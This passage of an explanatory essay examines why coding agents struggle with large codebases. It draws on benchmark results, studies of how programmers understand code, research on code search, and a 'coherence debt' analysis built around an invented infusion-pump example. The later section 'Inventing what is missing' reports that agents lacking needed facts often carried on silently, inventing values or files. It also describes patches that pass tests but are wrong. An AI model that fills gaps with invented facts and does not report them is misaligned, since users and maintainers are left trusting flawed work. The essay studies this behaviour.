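This kind of selection probably helps explain why DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores about 72% on DeepSWE but only about a third on ExpertCrowd-SWE, which Vrdoljak and colleagues deliberately made hard. The two benchmarks also use different grading methods, which may account for part of the gap.

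Contest organisers choose problems that are hard for people, while ExpertCrowd-SWE selects tasks that are hard for models. Comparing results on the two would therefore show a gap even for an agent equally good at both kinds of work.

The harness, the program around the model, can also lower a score. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reports that GPT-5.4-mini scored 38.3% on the benchmark in a harness that offered only a command line and 50.7% in OpenAI's Codex. Some of what looks like a model's weakness may therefore come from the harness.

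### The missing human score

AtCoder and the informatics olympiad have human scores to compare with those of AI systems. Repository benchmarks lack the human score that matters, that of a skilled programmer who has never seen the project and gets the same short request, no internet access, nobody to ask and a single submission.

The reference solutions' perfect scores cannot fill this gap, because the people who wrote the solutions generally knew the code already, and the benchmark designers kept only tasks whose reference solution passed.

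A newcomer would surely score lower. Some of the tasks that OpenAI audited may be impossible to complete from the description alone. OpenAI also notes that contributors and maintainers often discuss public issues and pull requests at length, and a solver working alone doesn't get that discussion. The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had previously accepted.

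How to interpret Claude Opus 5.5's 26.6% on ExpertCrowd-SWE depends on how skilled newcomers would score. If they earned full credit on 30% of their attempts, the model's score would mostly show how hard it is to change unfamiliar code correctly at the first attempt. If they managed 80%, agents would be missing something that people have.

How a newcomer compares with the agent would also depend on the time allowed. The newcomer might do worse in one afternoon but far better in a month, because people keep learning a codebase as they work on it.

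### What is left of the gap

Contamination, copied fixes and weak tests raise repository scores, so they make the gap look smaller than it is. Strict tests, selection for difficulty and a poor harness make it look larger.

On SWE-bench Verified, the errors that raise agents' scores probably outweigh those that lower them. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 75 of the 500 tasks, so overly strict tests can have lowered its score by at most 15 points. Weak tests may have raised it by as much as 26.8 points, or 134 tasks. The two errors would cancel out only if all 75 failed patches were correct and 59 of the 134 patches that the auditors caught were acceptable after all. Any benefit from contamination would inflate the score further.

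Newer benchmarks with unpublished tasks largely avoid contamination, but selection can pull their scores down.

Regardless of these corrections, passing the tests means less in a repository than in a contest. A contest entrant's goal is to pass the judge's tests, but a repository's tests are only an imperfect measure of the goal, and agents' patches often pass them while still doing something wrong or something a maintainer would reject. It is uncertain how often this happens with the newest models, or how much better a skilled programmer new to the codebase would do.

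## How programmers come to understand a large system

The fair human comparison for a coding agent is a skilled programmer who has never seen the project. Researchers in program comprehension have studied how such programmers work out what code does and why since the 1970s. A programmer who reads the code successfully forms a mental model of how the program works (the computer scientist Peter Naur spoke of a theory of the program) and can use it to predict what a change will do.

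*Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) compares six theories of how programmers come to understand code. In all six, readers match what they find in the code against what they already know about programming and the program's subject matter. The theories differ on where readers start.

### Guessing first

In Ruven Brooks's 1983 theory, the reader starts with a guess about the whole program and refines it until it matches particular lines. If the program manages a company's inventory, the reader assumes that it must calculate the inventory's cost, then that the cost must include storage, then that a loop adds up the amounts. These steps draw on knowledge of inventory management, accounting, arithmetic and the programming language. Brooks thought the reader was reconstructing how the original programmer got from the inventory problem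 to the code.

Readers confirm their guesses using beacons, features of the code that indicate its purpose. A statement that swaps two values inside a loop suggests sorting, and so does a procedure named Sort. In the invented infusion pump, a line that multiplies a rate by 1,000 and divides it by 60 would be a beacon for the conversion from mL/h to µL/min. Someone who knows how hospitals set drug rates might know to look for that line before seeing any code.

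Brooks relied on self-observation, but later experiments support the idea of beacons. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002), in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, found that experienced programmers concentrated on the important areas of a simple program, while novices hardly distinguished one area from another.

Guessing ahead works because programmers tend to write the same things in the same ways. Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), proposed that experts know many programming plans, which are standard code fragments for standard jobs. One plan for adding up a list is to start a total at zero and add each item to it. Experts also know conventions for combining plans, called rules of discourse. One of these rules is that code should not do two jobs at once in a way that readers won't expect.

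An earlier experiment showed what can happen when a program breaks that rule. Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold, in *Reading a Program Is Like Reading a Story (Well, Almost)* (1983), gave students who had taken about two semesters of programming or more a short program with one line missing. The students had to fill in the line without knowing what the program was for. Half of them got a conventional program, shown here in Python instead of the original Pascal:

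```python
total = 0
count = ____
n = 0
while n != 99999:
    n = read_number()
    if n != 99999:
        total += n
        count += 1
print(total / count)
```

It averages a list of numbers in which 99999 marks the end. The other half got a program that does the same job in an odd way:

```python
total = -99999
count = ____
n = 0
while n != 99999:
    n = read_number()
    total += n
    count += 1
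print(total / count)
```

The correct answer for the conventional program is 0, which 37 of 47 students gave. The correct answer for the odd one is −1, which only 3 of 44 students gave. (One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the table and the reported statistics match these figures.) The odd program adds the end marker to the total and counts it as a number, so it starts the total and the count low enough to compensate. With the list 10, 20, 99999, a count that starts at −1 ends at 2 and gives an average of 15, while a count that starts at 0 ends at 3 and gives 10.

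Soloway and colleagues do not list the wrong answers, but most of the 41 students who failed probably wrote 0 out of habit. The three who succeeded took about four minutes, compared with a little over two for a correct answer on the conventional program. The odd program is shorter and has fewer nested parts, so it scored as easier on the complexity measures of the time.

The pump's configuration file is easy to misread in a similar way. A reader who expects a hospital's limit to be in mL/h will see 1,667, and nothing about the number will prompt them to check the unit.

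### Reading first

In *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, Pennington (1986) found that expert programmers learn a passage's steps in detail before they grasp what it is for. Pennington had expected the opposite order, which would follow if experts read by recognising plans.

Pennington tested 80 professional programmers, half of whom worked in COBOL and half in FORTRAN. They had about ten years' experience on average. Each spent four and a half minutes studying each of eight 15-line passages from programs in use at Chicago-area organisations.

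After each passage, the programmers saw single lines and decided whether each had been in it. People recognise an item faster just after seeing another they have stored with it, so the response times show how the programmers grouped the code in memory. Seeing one line sped up recognition of another more when the two came from the same block in the order of execution, such as two lines that set starting values, than when they served the same purpose, such as setting a total to zero and later adding to it. The difference was 105 milliseconds on average and 237 among the quarter of programmers who understood the passages best.

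Answers to questions about the passages pointed the same way:

| Subject of the question | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Single operations (is this total set to zero?) | 15% |
| Control flow, the order in which things happen | 21% |
| Data flow (does this value affect that one?) | 28% |
| The program's state at a given moment | 30% |
| Purpose (does the program compute an average?) | 34% |

A program that computes an average sets starting values, keeps a running sum and divides at the end, often in three separate places. A reader who understands the code in each place still has to connect the three to see that they compute an average.

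Fifteen lines without context might force anyone to read from the bottom up, so Pennington invited 40 of the programmers back to study a 200-line program that tracked space for cables in building designs. They were told that a colleague was about to go on holiday and the program urgently needed a change. After 45 minutes of study, they again did best on questions about the order of events and worse on questions about purpose. After a correction for lucky guesses, the stronger half got about 40% of the questions wrong and the weaker half about 60%. They might have done better with the code in front of them instead of answering from memory.

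They then had 30 minutes to change the program to produce an extra output file and a list of exceptions. When they answered a matching set of questions afterwards, the pattern had reversed, and they did best on data flow and purpose and worse on the order of events. The extra time with the code may explain part of this, but programmers who had to think aloud while they worked shifted more than those who worked in silence for the same time. Pennington therefore gives more weight to the task itself, which suggests that people learn what code is for when they have to do something with it.

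The mistake in the pump concerns data flow, which the programmers Pennington studied understood less well than control flow on a first reading. A newcomer can know that the screen module runs before the motor driver without knowing what happens to the number between them.

### Switching between the two

Von Mayrhauser and Vans think that programmers both test guesses about what the code does and build up a picture from its statements. Someone who has worked on many similar programs can begin with guesses, while someone facing a new kind of code has to begin with the statements. Programmers switch between the two as they go. A programmer reading line by line may notice a beacon, or telltale sign, of sorting, guess that the code sorts customer records, and search for evidence. If the search leads to a passage that makes no sense, the programmer goes back to reading line by line.

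For the thesis *A multi-level code comprehension model for large scale software*, Vans observed 11 maintenance engineers doing various tasks on large production code.

Von Mayrhauser and Vans sorted the existing experiments on program comprehension by program size and found that most used programs of less than 900 lines, and only one looked at elements of comprehension in code of more than 40,000 lines. They also point out that most theories assume a reader who wants to understand all of the code, when many maintenance jobs need only a part. Nobody could understand all of a codebase as large as those in SWE-bench.

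### How much people read

In a 1987 study, Littman, Pinto, Letovsky and Soloway examined how people choose what to read before they change a program. They found two equally common strategies. Systematic readers traced in detail how control and data passed between the program's subroutines before they changed anything. As-needed readers tried to find the part that had to change and studied only that.

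Reading as needed is risky, as *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (Letovsky and Soloway, 1986) had already described. Maintainers are usually under pressure to make the change, and an understanding based only on local clues can be wrong. The parts of a delocalized plan lie in different places in the program. The pump's cap on the delivery rate, for example, depends on a limit in one file, a comparison in another and an alarm in a third, and none of them looks incomplete to someone who reads it alone.

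Programmers may give up systematic reading as programs grow, even though it looks safer. Koenemann and Robertson (1991), in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, asked 12 programmers with 4 to 15 years' experience to change a 636-line program that formats text for printing. None of them read systematically. On average, each looked at a fifth of the program's procedures, which held less than a third of its lines, and nobody looked at more than about half. They never saw even a mention of 24% of the procedures.

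Three of the 12 had to centre the headers and footers that the program prints on each page. They started with a general description of the program and then looked for the code that did the printing. When they couldn't find it, they reasoned from the user's point of view that a procedure called `page`, which starts a new page, probably printed the footer too. All three reached the footer procedure, `putfoot`, at the thirteenth step. Some had already guessed that there must be a matching `puthead`. Both procedures call a third, `puttl`, and all three programmers began writing the change as soon as they got to code they would have to edit.

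The other nine worked in much the same way. They relied heavily on names, and they used charts of the program's structure early on, then less and less as they got closer to the code. They turned to written documentation mostly when they were stuck. People worked through the execution of a passage step by step only twice in the experiment. A quarter of the procedures were never opened by any of the 12. Most of these were small utilities such as `max` and `isdigit`, which people could understand well enough from their names, but a few were complex and important.

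The programmers generally did well but missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. Koenemann and Robertson believe the programmers would have found most of these errors immediately if they could have run the changed program, which the experiment did not allow. But running a program exposes an error only if the input triggers it, and the pump's existing tests include no such input.

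This result is limited by its small sample of twelve people, with three on each task. The experimenter also handed over code and documentation one piece at a time, on request, which may have discouraged participants from reading the whole program. However, they said afterwards that they had worked as they normally do.

Koenemann and Robertson attribute the difference from Littman's study to size, since their program was considerably larger. This is plausible, and programmers working on bigger systems have little choice but to read selectively. Koenemann and Robertson's participants covered at most about 212 lines in an average of 28 minutes, or 450 lines an hour, including the time it took to write the change. At that pace, reading an average SWE-bench codebase once would take about 970 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work. Skimming is faster but can miss details such as the units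 of a number.

### The questions people ask

If programmers can't read everything, their success depends on asking the right questions. In *Asking and Answering Questions during a Programming Change Task*, Sillito, Murphy and De Volder (2008) studied what programmers need to know about a codebase to change it, and how they find it out. They observed newcomers making assigned changes to a medium-sized codebase, and industrial programmers working on their own tasks in code they already had experience with.

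The researchers catalogued 44 kinds of question in four categories, as jifengwu2k lists them in *Paper Reading* (2022). The questions below are invented ones about the pump:

- **Finding a focus point.** Where does the program handle the rate that a nurse enters?
- **Expanding a focus point.** What else uses that rate, and what calls the motor driver?
- **Understanding a subgraph,** that is, a group of connected parts. How does the rate get from the screen to the motor, and what happens to it on the way?
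- **Questions over groups of subgraphs.** How does the path that the rate takes relate to the one that sets off the alarm, and what else will a change to the first affect?

Answering the later questions requires understanding more of the program. Searching for "rate" can be enough to answer the first, but the answer to the last is not in any single line of code.

Programmers ask such questions often. *Live Programming and Software Evolution* (2019) partly repeated the study in an environment that shows programmers the effects of their edits as they type. It recorded 1,161 questions in 17 sessions, about 68 per session. Eight kinds of question were missing from the original catalogue.

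Programmers also leave questions unanswered. Another follow-up, *Asking and Answering Questions during a Programming Change Task in Pharo Language* (2014), looked at a language in which code need not state what type of data a variable holds. Partly because this information was missing, some participants based their changes on assumptions.

### Time, skill and newcomers

It is hard to say exactly how much of their working time programmers spend understanding code. Pennington cites an estimate that professionals spend more than half their time modifying existing programs, most of which somebody else wrote, but that figure includes writing and testing as well as reading. Todisco, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *TARS*, say only that developers spend a substantial part of their time searching for, reading and making sense of other people's code.

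Todisco's team also timed 18 people, a mix of practitioners, researchers and students, as they explained short Java passages with the comments removed. Without AI help, they took an average of five minutes per passage. Most of the explanations were only partly correct and typically missed finer details.

Some people are much better at understanding programs than others, and formal background does not seem to be the reason. In Pennington's first experiment, scores did not depend on level of education, college subject or whether the person had taught programming. When the 40 programmers who came back summarised the cable program, 30% of the weaker half's statements were vague, such as that the program reads and writes many files, compared with 14% of the stronger half's. Von Mayrhauser and Vans add that experts abandon doubtful guesses much sooner than novices and tend to get an overview before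 going into detail.

The programmers in Pennington's and Koenemann's experiments had not seen the programs before. Pennington's spent an hour and a quarter studying and modifying 200 lines and still made many errors on questions about the code. Yet most of Koenemann's made a sensible change to a program three times as long in about half an hour. A newcomer can evidently make a small change well before understanding the program, while missing some of the change's effects on distant parts of the code.

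That gives only a rough idea of how a newcomer would do on a repository benchmark, because the median change in ExpertCrowd-SWE is about three-quarters as long as Koenemann's entire program. Neither experiment lasted longer than an afternoon, so they can't show how quickly understanding grows over weeks and months on the same project. Sillito's study did include people who already knew their code, but they worked on different tasks from the newcomers, so it does not measure how much that experience helped them.

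### What understanding is good for

A mental model of a program, even a partial one, lets a programmer do three things that matter when changing it:

- **Predict effects.** A programmer who knows how data moves through the pump can tell, before running anything, that a cap applied to the nurse's entry will compare mL/h with µL/min.
- **Notice what is missing.** In Brooks's theory, a guess can fail because the reader finds no code to confirm it. Either the code is somewhere else or the program lacks something it ought to have. Someone who expects a pump to warn the nurse when it overrides a setting will look for the alarm, although the request to cap the rate never mentions one.
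- **Know when to stop reading.** Whoever reads only part of a program has to judge that the rest won't matter. According to von Mayrhauser and Vans, people go on until they believe they understand the code, and that belief can be wrong. Pennington did not measure confidence but suspected, from watching people work, that some of those who made many errors felt sure they had understood.

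## Finding the code that matters

An agent reads only part of a large codebase, and its searches determine which part. If the searches miss a file relevant to the change, the agent will usually write its patch as if the file didn't exist.

### From a request to lines of code

The pump request was to cap the delivery rate at the configured maximum. An agent gets from those words to the right lines in stages:

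1. **Search terms.** The model picks words that the code might contain. "Rate" comes straight from the request, while "limit" is a guess at what another programmer would have called a maximum.
2. **Candidate files.** The model judges from the file names and snippets in the results which files to open.
3. **Reading.** The open files contain new names, and the agent can search for those in turn.
4. **Lines.** The agent decides which lines to change and which other lines the change depends on.

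Suppose the motor driver's main function is `set_speed(ul_min)`. A search for "limit" returns hundreds of lines, including limits on login attempts and log file size, but misses this function, as does a search for "rate". The agent could have learned from the name `ul_min` that the motor works in µL/min. It can still find the function if it opens the conversion step, which calls `set_speed`.

### What each kind of search misses

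**Text search**, usually with a tool called grep, takes a word or pattern and returns every line that contains it. It needs no preparation and works on any file, including configuration files, but it does not rank the results by importance. *Why coding agents fail in large codebases*, by Sourcegraph, which sells code search tools, gives an example from Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines. A search for "allocate" returns 47 lines, while an index returns the one definition that matters and the 12 places that call it.

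**Embedding-based retrieval** takes a description in ordinary English and returns the passages closest to it in meaning. An embedding model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that similar texts get similar vectors. The search tool that Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, gave their agents splits code into functions, classes and other units and stores a vector for each token. It compares every token of the query with every token of a unit, keeps the best match for each query token, and adds these up:

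score(query, unit) = Σ over query tokens *q* of [ max over unit tokens *u* of similarity(*q*, *u*) ]

By default, the agent gets the ten highest-scoring units, each with its location and a short snippet. A query about how fast the pump pushes fluid could find `set_speed` without sharing a word with it. But a configuration line with an unexplained 1,667 has little meaning to match. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) adds that splitting code into pieces loses the connections between files.

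**An index of definitions and references** takes the name of a function or class and returns where the code defines it, what calls it and what it calls. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes one such tool, CodeGraph, which builds its index by parsing the whole repository. If the agent asks what the conversion step calls, the index returns `set_speed`. However, the agent must already have a name to look up, and agents with CodeGraph still used text search for configuration files, documentation and error messages.

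Most agents rely on text search. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examines the source code of 13 coding agents and lists eight that let the model search by keyword. Only one gives the model embedding search as a tool.

Text search works well when the request contains useful words. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, tested agents on 274 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. Codex, using text search, ranked a correct file first on 91% of them, compared with 73% for LocAgent, which navigates a graph of the code's structure. These figures are probably too high for private code, because the projects are well known and models can often name the right file from the issue alone. When text search failed, the agent had typically stopped at a call to a function without reaching the function itself. Lin's team then added comments to the code listing each function's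 callers and other links. This raised the share of tasks on which Codex's top five guesses covered every function to be changed by only 2.2 points, but it roughly halved the variation between runs.

Keyword search does much worse when the request shares no words with the code, as *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (2026) found for several leading methods. In *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, Paipuru (2026) tested the same weakness on a web application with 40 files. One task adds a parameter to the `BaseRepository` class. The change also requires editing `database.py`, which creates objects of that kind but shares no words with the request. On ten tasks like this, Claude Code opened 76% of the necessary files unaided and 99% with a tool that lists the files connected to a given file.

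The whole application has about 3,500 lines, which would easily fit in the model's context window, so a larger window would not have helped. But Paipuru chose these tasks because the links in the graph led to the missing files, which favoured the tool. Paipuru also counted a file as found once the agent opened it, whether or not the agent then changed it correctly. The agents did not use the tool in 58% of the runs in which they had it, despite being told to use it.

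Embeddings can help weaker models, which are worse at guessing search terms. Lasbordes and colleagues trained a very small model to find the files behind SWE-bench Lite issues, once with text search alone and once with embedding search added. They measured F1, which combines recall (the share of needed items that the agent found) with precision (the share of the items it picked that were needed). With embeddings, the model scored higher on files (67.3 against 63.8) but much lower on functions (9.5 against 25.1). An agent that finds the right file still has to read the code to find the right lines.

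### How much of the needed code agents find

*ContextBench* (2026) measures this on 1,136 tasks from 66 projects. It draws them from four existing benchmarks, favoring tasks that few agents had solved or whose fixes were spread across many files.

To determine what code an agent needed to see, experienced developers traced the functions, classes and data that each reference patch depends on. They then gave GPT-5 only this code. If at least one of its attempts passed the tests, another developer removed anything unnecessary. If none did, two more developers traced the dependencies from scratch, and all three agreed on a final version. The final selections average about 460 lines in four files per task. Another valid fix might need other code, but on 82 tasks with two working patches, the code selected for each patch overlapped by 95% on average.

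The researchers compared five harnesses running GPT-5, and then four models in the simplest harness, mini-SWE-agent, which finds code with plain shell commands. Each combination ran on a 500-task subset.

| Harness | Model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5 | 68% | 71% | 61% | 30% | 47.2% |
| Agentless | GPT-5 | 61% | 35% | 46% | 32% | 45.2% |
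| SWE-agent | GPT-5 | 73% | 54% | 48% | 23% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 73% | 40% | 47% | 20% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | GPT-5 | 72% | 34% | 58% | 20% | 51.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 67% | 59% | 37% | 53.0% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 75% | 31% | 53% | 36.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Devstral 2 | 66% | 69% | 40% | 49% | 40.2% |

The elaborate harnesses did not retrieve code better than the simpler Mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent found more of the needed lines and picked fewer irrelevant files than Prometheus, which builds a graph of the repository, or Agentless, which uses embeddings. The researchers conclude that agent designers may be over-engineering retrieval. Three of the four elaborate harnesses still solved slightly more tasks, perhaps because their extra machinery helps at other stages.

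GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found more of the needed lines than the other two models and also solved more tasks. Four models are too few to show that better retrieval caused the better results, because a stronger model is likely to be better at both. All four date from 2025, and newer models may well search better.

### Where codebase size starts to matter

Simple search may not be enough in very large codebases. *CodeScaleBench* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a Sourcegraph benchmark of 370 tasks on more than 40 open-source projects. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted the tasks in two ways. In one, it had all the source files and its usual tools. In the other, it had no source files and had to use Sourcegraph's search tools, which include keyword search, embedding search and an index of references.

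On codebases of fewer than 400,000 lines, Sourcegraph's tools lowered the average score by 0.080 on a scale from 0 to 1. Between 400,000 and 2 million lines, they raised it by 0.259. The average SWE-bench codebase has 438,000 lines, close to the 400,000-line boundary.

Sourcegraph attributes the difficulty to how fast the number of possible paths grows. If every file refers to three others, there can be 81 files four steps away and 6,561 files eight steps away. In one task, the agent had to trace how resources are allocated in Kubernetes, a codebase of 1.4 million lines and 22,000 files. With local files, it followed references for 6,000 seconds and produced nothing. With the search tools, it finished in 89 seconds and scored 0.90.

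An agent can also stop searching after finding only some of the relevant code. In a task to restructure part of a Java finance library, the agent with local files changed two of the seven affected files and scored 0.32, while the agent with the search tools found all seven and scored 0.80.

Sourcegraph sells the tools it was testing and designed most of the tasks, so independent researchers would need to confirm the result. Jarmak does publish the complete record of every run and is open about the benchmark's faults. An early audit found nearly 30 faults, and in some runs the agent that was supposed to have no local source code recovered it from the project's version history. An AI agent also compiled the list of files each task required. Measured against that list, the search tools raised the share of needed files that agents found from 13% to 28%, so agents still missed most of them.

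Haiku is also a weak model, and a stronger one might need less help. Sourcegraph reports that in a later test of only nine tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Sourcegraph's tools averaged 0.698, while the more powerful Claude Fable 5 with local files averaged 0.568.

### Why a summary cannot replace the code

An agent could read less by working from a short summary of each file. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) tested this on 15 classes from three Python projects, with three questions about the behaviour of each class, based on the project's tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 27 of the 45 questions correctly when it saw the source code, but only 4 when it saw a summary. It made no difference whether a leading model or a very small one had written the summary. The summaries were about a sixth as long as the code, and longer ones might have preserved more.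 But a summary of the pump's motor driver could easily say that it sets the motor's speed and leave out the unit.

Sam-Bodden also removed the search step by using an oracle (a source of correct answers that no real agent has) to supply the files that the reference patch changes. The experiment used all 70 usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose fixes touch more than one file. The model solved 19 tasks when given the complete files, 25 when given only the parts that needed changing, and 23 when given those parts plus outlines of the remaining code. These differences are too small to rank the three versions, because an identical rerun changed the outcome on 6 tasks. The model could not run code or look up anything else, so an agent would probably do better. Still, the model failed about two-thirds of the tasks even though it had the right code.

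### How much better search could explain

Other researchers have measured how much agents gain from being told exactly which lines to change. *Beyond Localization* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three program-repair systems running DeepSeek-V3 on SWE-bench Lite. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested it with agents running several models on tasks from three benchmarks. The last column below shows the net reduction in failures.

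| Study | System or type of task | Solved unaided | Solved when told where to edit | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Agentless | 28.0% | 40.3% | 17% |
| Zhao and colleagues | KGCompass | 29.3% | 43.0% | 19% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ExpeRepair | 32.7% | 39.0% | 9% |
| Li and colleagues | Bug fixes | 23.2% | 37.1% | 18% |
| Li and colleagues | New features | 13.3% | 21.6% | 10% |
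| Li and colleagues | Restructuring code | 28.4% | 39.0% | 15% |

By this measure, perfect localization would remove between a tenth and a fifth of failures. Real improvements in search have removed fewer. *IssueExec* (2026) describes a method that uses tests to trace an issue to the code responsible. Using it in Agentless raised the share of SWE-bench Lite tasks solved from 32.0% to 37.7%.

But finding the right lines is nearly essential. Agentless solved only 1.2% of tasks when its search missed them, and ExpeRepair solved none. Even when their searches found the right lines, the three systems solved only 35% to 46% of tasks.

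An agent has to find both the lines to edit and the code that the edit depends on. Agents solved 14.5 percentage points more of the bug fixes when Li's team told them which functions the patch should call, a slightly larger gain than they got from knowing where to edit. Giving them the tests for the requested change helped far more, adding 42 to 46 points across the three types of task. Most of that gain remained when the researchers replaced the tests with a plain-language list of the tests' requirements, so the agents mainly lacked a precise statement of the task. Agents given every kind of information in the study, including the tests, solved at least 97% of the tasks.

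Search may account for a larger share of failures in large private codebases and in changes that span dozens of files than it does in these experiments, where most tasks come from well-known open-source projects and many need only a small fix. The experiments also used older models, and the newest ones may gain less from better search.

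## Having the needed facts at the moment of editing

An agent that has opened the right files can still write a wrong patch if it lacks a fact the patch depends on. Mohammadi and colleagues count such missing facts as an edit's coherence debt. In August 2026 they tested the idea by controlling what an agent could know when it made an edit.

### Counting what is missing

They describe a task as a graph whose points are facts that bear on the patch, such as a function's name, a setting's value, the result a test expects or a rule for updating old code. A line connects two facts if changing or relying on one requires the other to agree. A tool can find some of these lines in the code, for example where one file loads another. It will miss others, because a test or a paragraph of documentation can constrain a function without any visible link to it.

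Each edit requires some of these facts. Call the required facts C, the facts in the agent's recent context R, and the facts in the model's parametric memory K. The coherence debt of the edit is

debt = | C − (R ∪ K) |

The union R ∪ K holds every fact in at least one of the two places. The minus sign removes those facts from C, and the bars count what remains. The count is the same whichever source supplies a fact.

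Take the infusion pump again, and the agent that read the screen module and the configuration file before adding the cap. Its edit requires at least five facts:

| Required fact | Where it comes from | Does the agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The screen passes on the nurse's entry in mL/h | Screen module | Yes, it read the file |
| The stored limit is 1,667 | Configuration file | Yes, it read the file |
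| 1 mL/h is 16.67 µL/min | Training | Yes, from parametric memory |
| The stored limit is in µL/min | Motor driver | No |
| The alarm sounds only if the code sets a flag | Alarm module | No |

R covers two of the five facts and K covers one, which leaves two missing. The agent still has to write something, so it guesses both. It assumes that the limit is in mL/h, like the nurse's entry, and that nothing else in the program needs to know when the cap applies.

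Opening the motor driver would reduce the debt to one and prevent the overdose, but the alarm would stay silent. The formula counts both facts equally, although one is far more dangerous to miss.

### Supplying and withholding facts

To make sure the models started with none of the needed facts, the researchers invented four software libraries (bundles of reusable code), each in a different programming language, and the changes between version 1 and version 2 of each. In the Python library, for instance, `strict = True` became `mode = 'strict'`. The models had to update three files to the new version, and a script checked 12 requirements.

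Seven models attempted the updates without access to the files or the rules, and none of the 154 trials met a single requirement. When the researchers put the list of changes and the source files in the prompt, 299 of 300 trials met at least 9 of the 12 requirements, and 213 met all 12.

Nobody could guess invented names, so the researchers treat this result mainly as a check on their method. The script also checked each file for particular pieces of text, and a model can partly pass that check by copying. A fifth invented library is more interesting because its interface resembled features of two existing languages, Rust and Elm. Still without any of the rules, five models worked from the resemblance and most often met 3 of the library's 12 requirements.

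Real libraries fall in between, because models remember part of them. The researchers asked the models to update code that used Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data, again without showing them any files. In 32 of 36 trials, the updated code passed the same 53 of 79 tests. The researchers then renamed the library and its parts (`BaseModel` became `RexBase`, for example). After that, 66 of 70 trials, spread across all seven models, passed the same 24 tests. The models had memorised much the same facts about Pydantic and lost much the same ones when the names changed. A model from one company may therefore miss errors of this kind when it reviews a patch written by another company's model.

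A third experiment measured what each missing fact costs. The researchers wrote programs with eight independent groups of files. Each group depended on a secret number that appeared in only one place, and four tests checked each group. They then removed the number from some of the groups:

| Numbers withheld | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median tests passed, out of 32 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

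Each missing number caused exactly the four tests that depended on it to fail. The failures add up this way because the groups of tests were unrelated.

Using more tokens did not make up for missing facts. The researchers ran six pairings of a model and a harness on complete tasks, and all 144 trials passed every test. When they retested five of the pairings with half the facts withheld, all five scored between 50% and 53%, regardless of how many tokens they used. On the complete tasks, total input ranged from about 294,000 to 3.75 million tokens, a factor of 12.8, while the largest context at any one moment varied only by a factor of 1.8. Most of the difference in total input came from the number of steps, because a harness sends the whole conversation to the model again at each step. The pairing that used the fewest tokens made five tool calls, and the one that used the most made 79. Token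 totals exaggerate the difference in price, since providers charge much less for text they have recently processed.

### Inventing what is missing

An agent that lacks a fact could stop and report the gap. To see how often agents do this, Mohammadi's team withheld all eight numbers and recorded what each agent did.

| Model | Harness | Trials | Reported being blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Claude Code | 8 | 8 |
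| Claude Fable | Claude Code | 8 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet | Claude Code | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | Codex | 8 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | opencode | 6 | 0 |

In 29 of the 46 trials, the agent carried on without reporting a problem. In three of its eight trials, Haiku created a missing file itself. Others left placeholders or filled in their own numbers.

Mohammadi and colleagues call the reporting rate a property of the model. That is fair for the four Claude models, whose rates ranged from one trial in eight to every trial even though they all ran in the same harness. GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 each ran in a different harness, so either the model or the harness could explain their reporting rates of zero.

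The harness also seems to matter. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses on tasks with unclear or missing instructions, 20,160 runs in total. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models, though mostly because of NullClaw. The five models came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the makers of GLM, so the study cannot show whether moving Claude models from Claude Code to another harness would change their behavior as much.

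Agents also ask too few questions when only a person could supply the missing fact. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) took 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each. Agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about these gaps. With complete information, four leading models of early 2026 solved 67% to 85% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to notice the gaps and ask, they solved 1% to 9%.

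The agents' questions were better than the collapse in pass rates suggests. They covered 24% to 36% of the gaps, but the researchers had chosen tasks that an agent could hardly pass without filling every gap. An agent that notices each of four gaps independently with probability 0.35 will notice all four in only about 1.5% of attempts.

Agents can stop sooner on a blocked task if they have a simple way to report the problem. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) blocked repair tasks that agents could otherwise solve, for example by making the source folder read-only. Among runs that needed outside help, 98.6% gathered enough evidence to show that they needed it, yet 33.5% kept going until they used up their 80 steps. A tool for handing the problem to a human cut the share of runs that used up their steps from 34.0% to 6.7%.

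The tool may help less with missing facts. An agent that tries to write to a read-only folder gets an error message, but one that never opens the pump's alarm module gets no message, and its patch still runs and passes the existing tests.

### When two facts disagree

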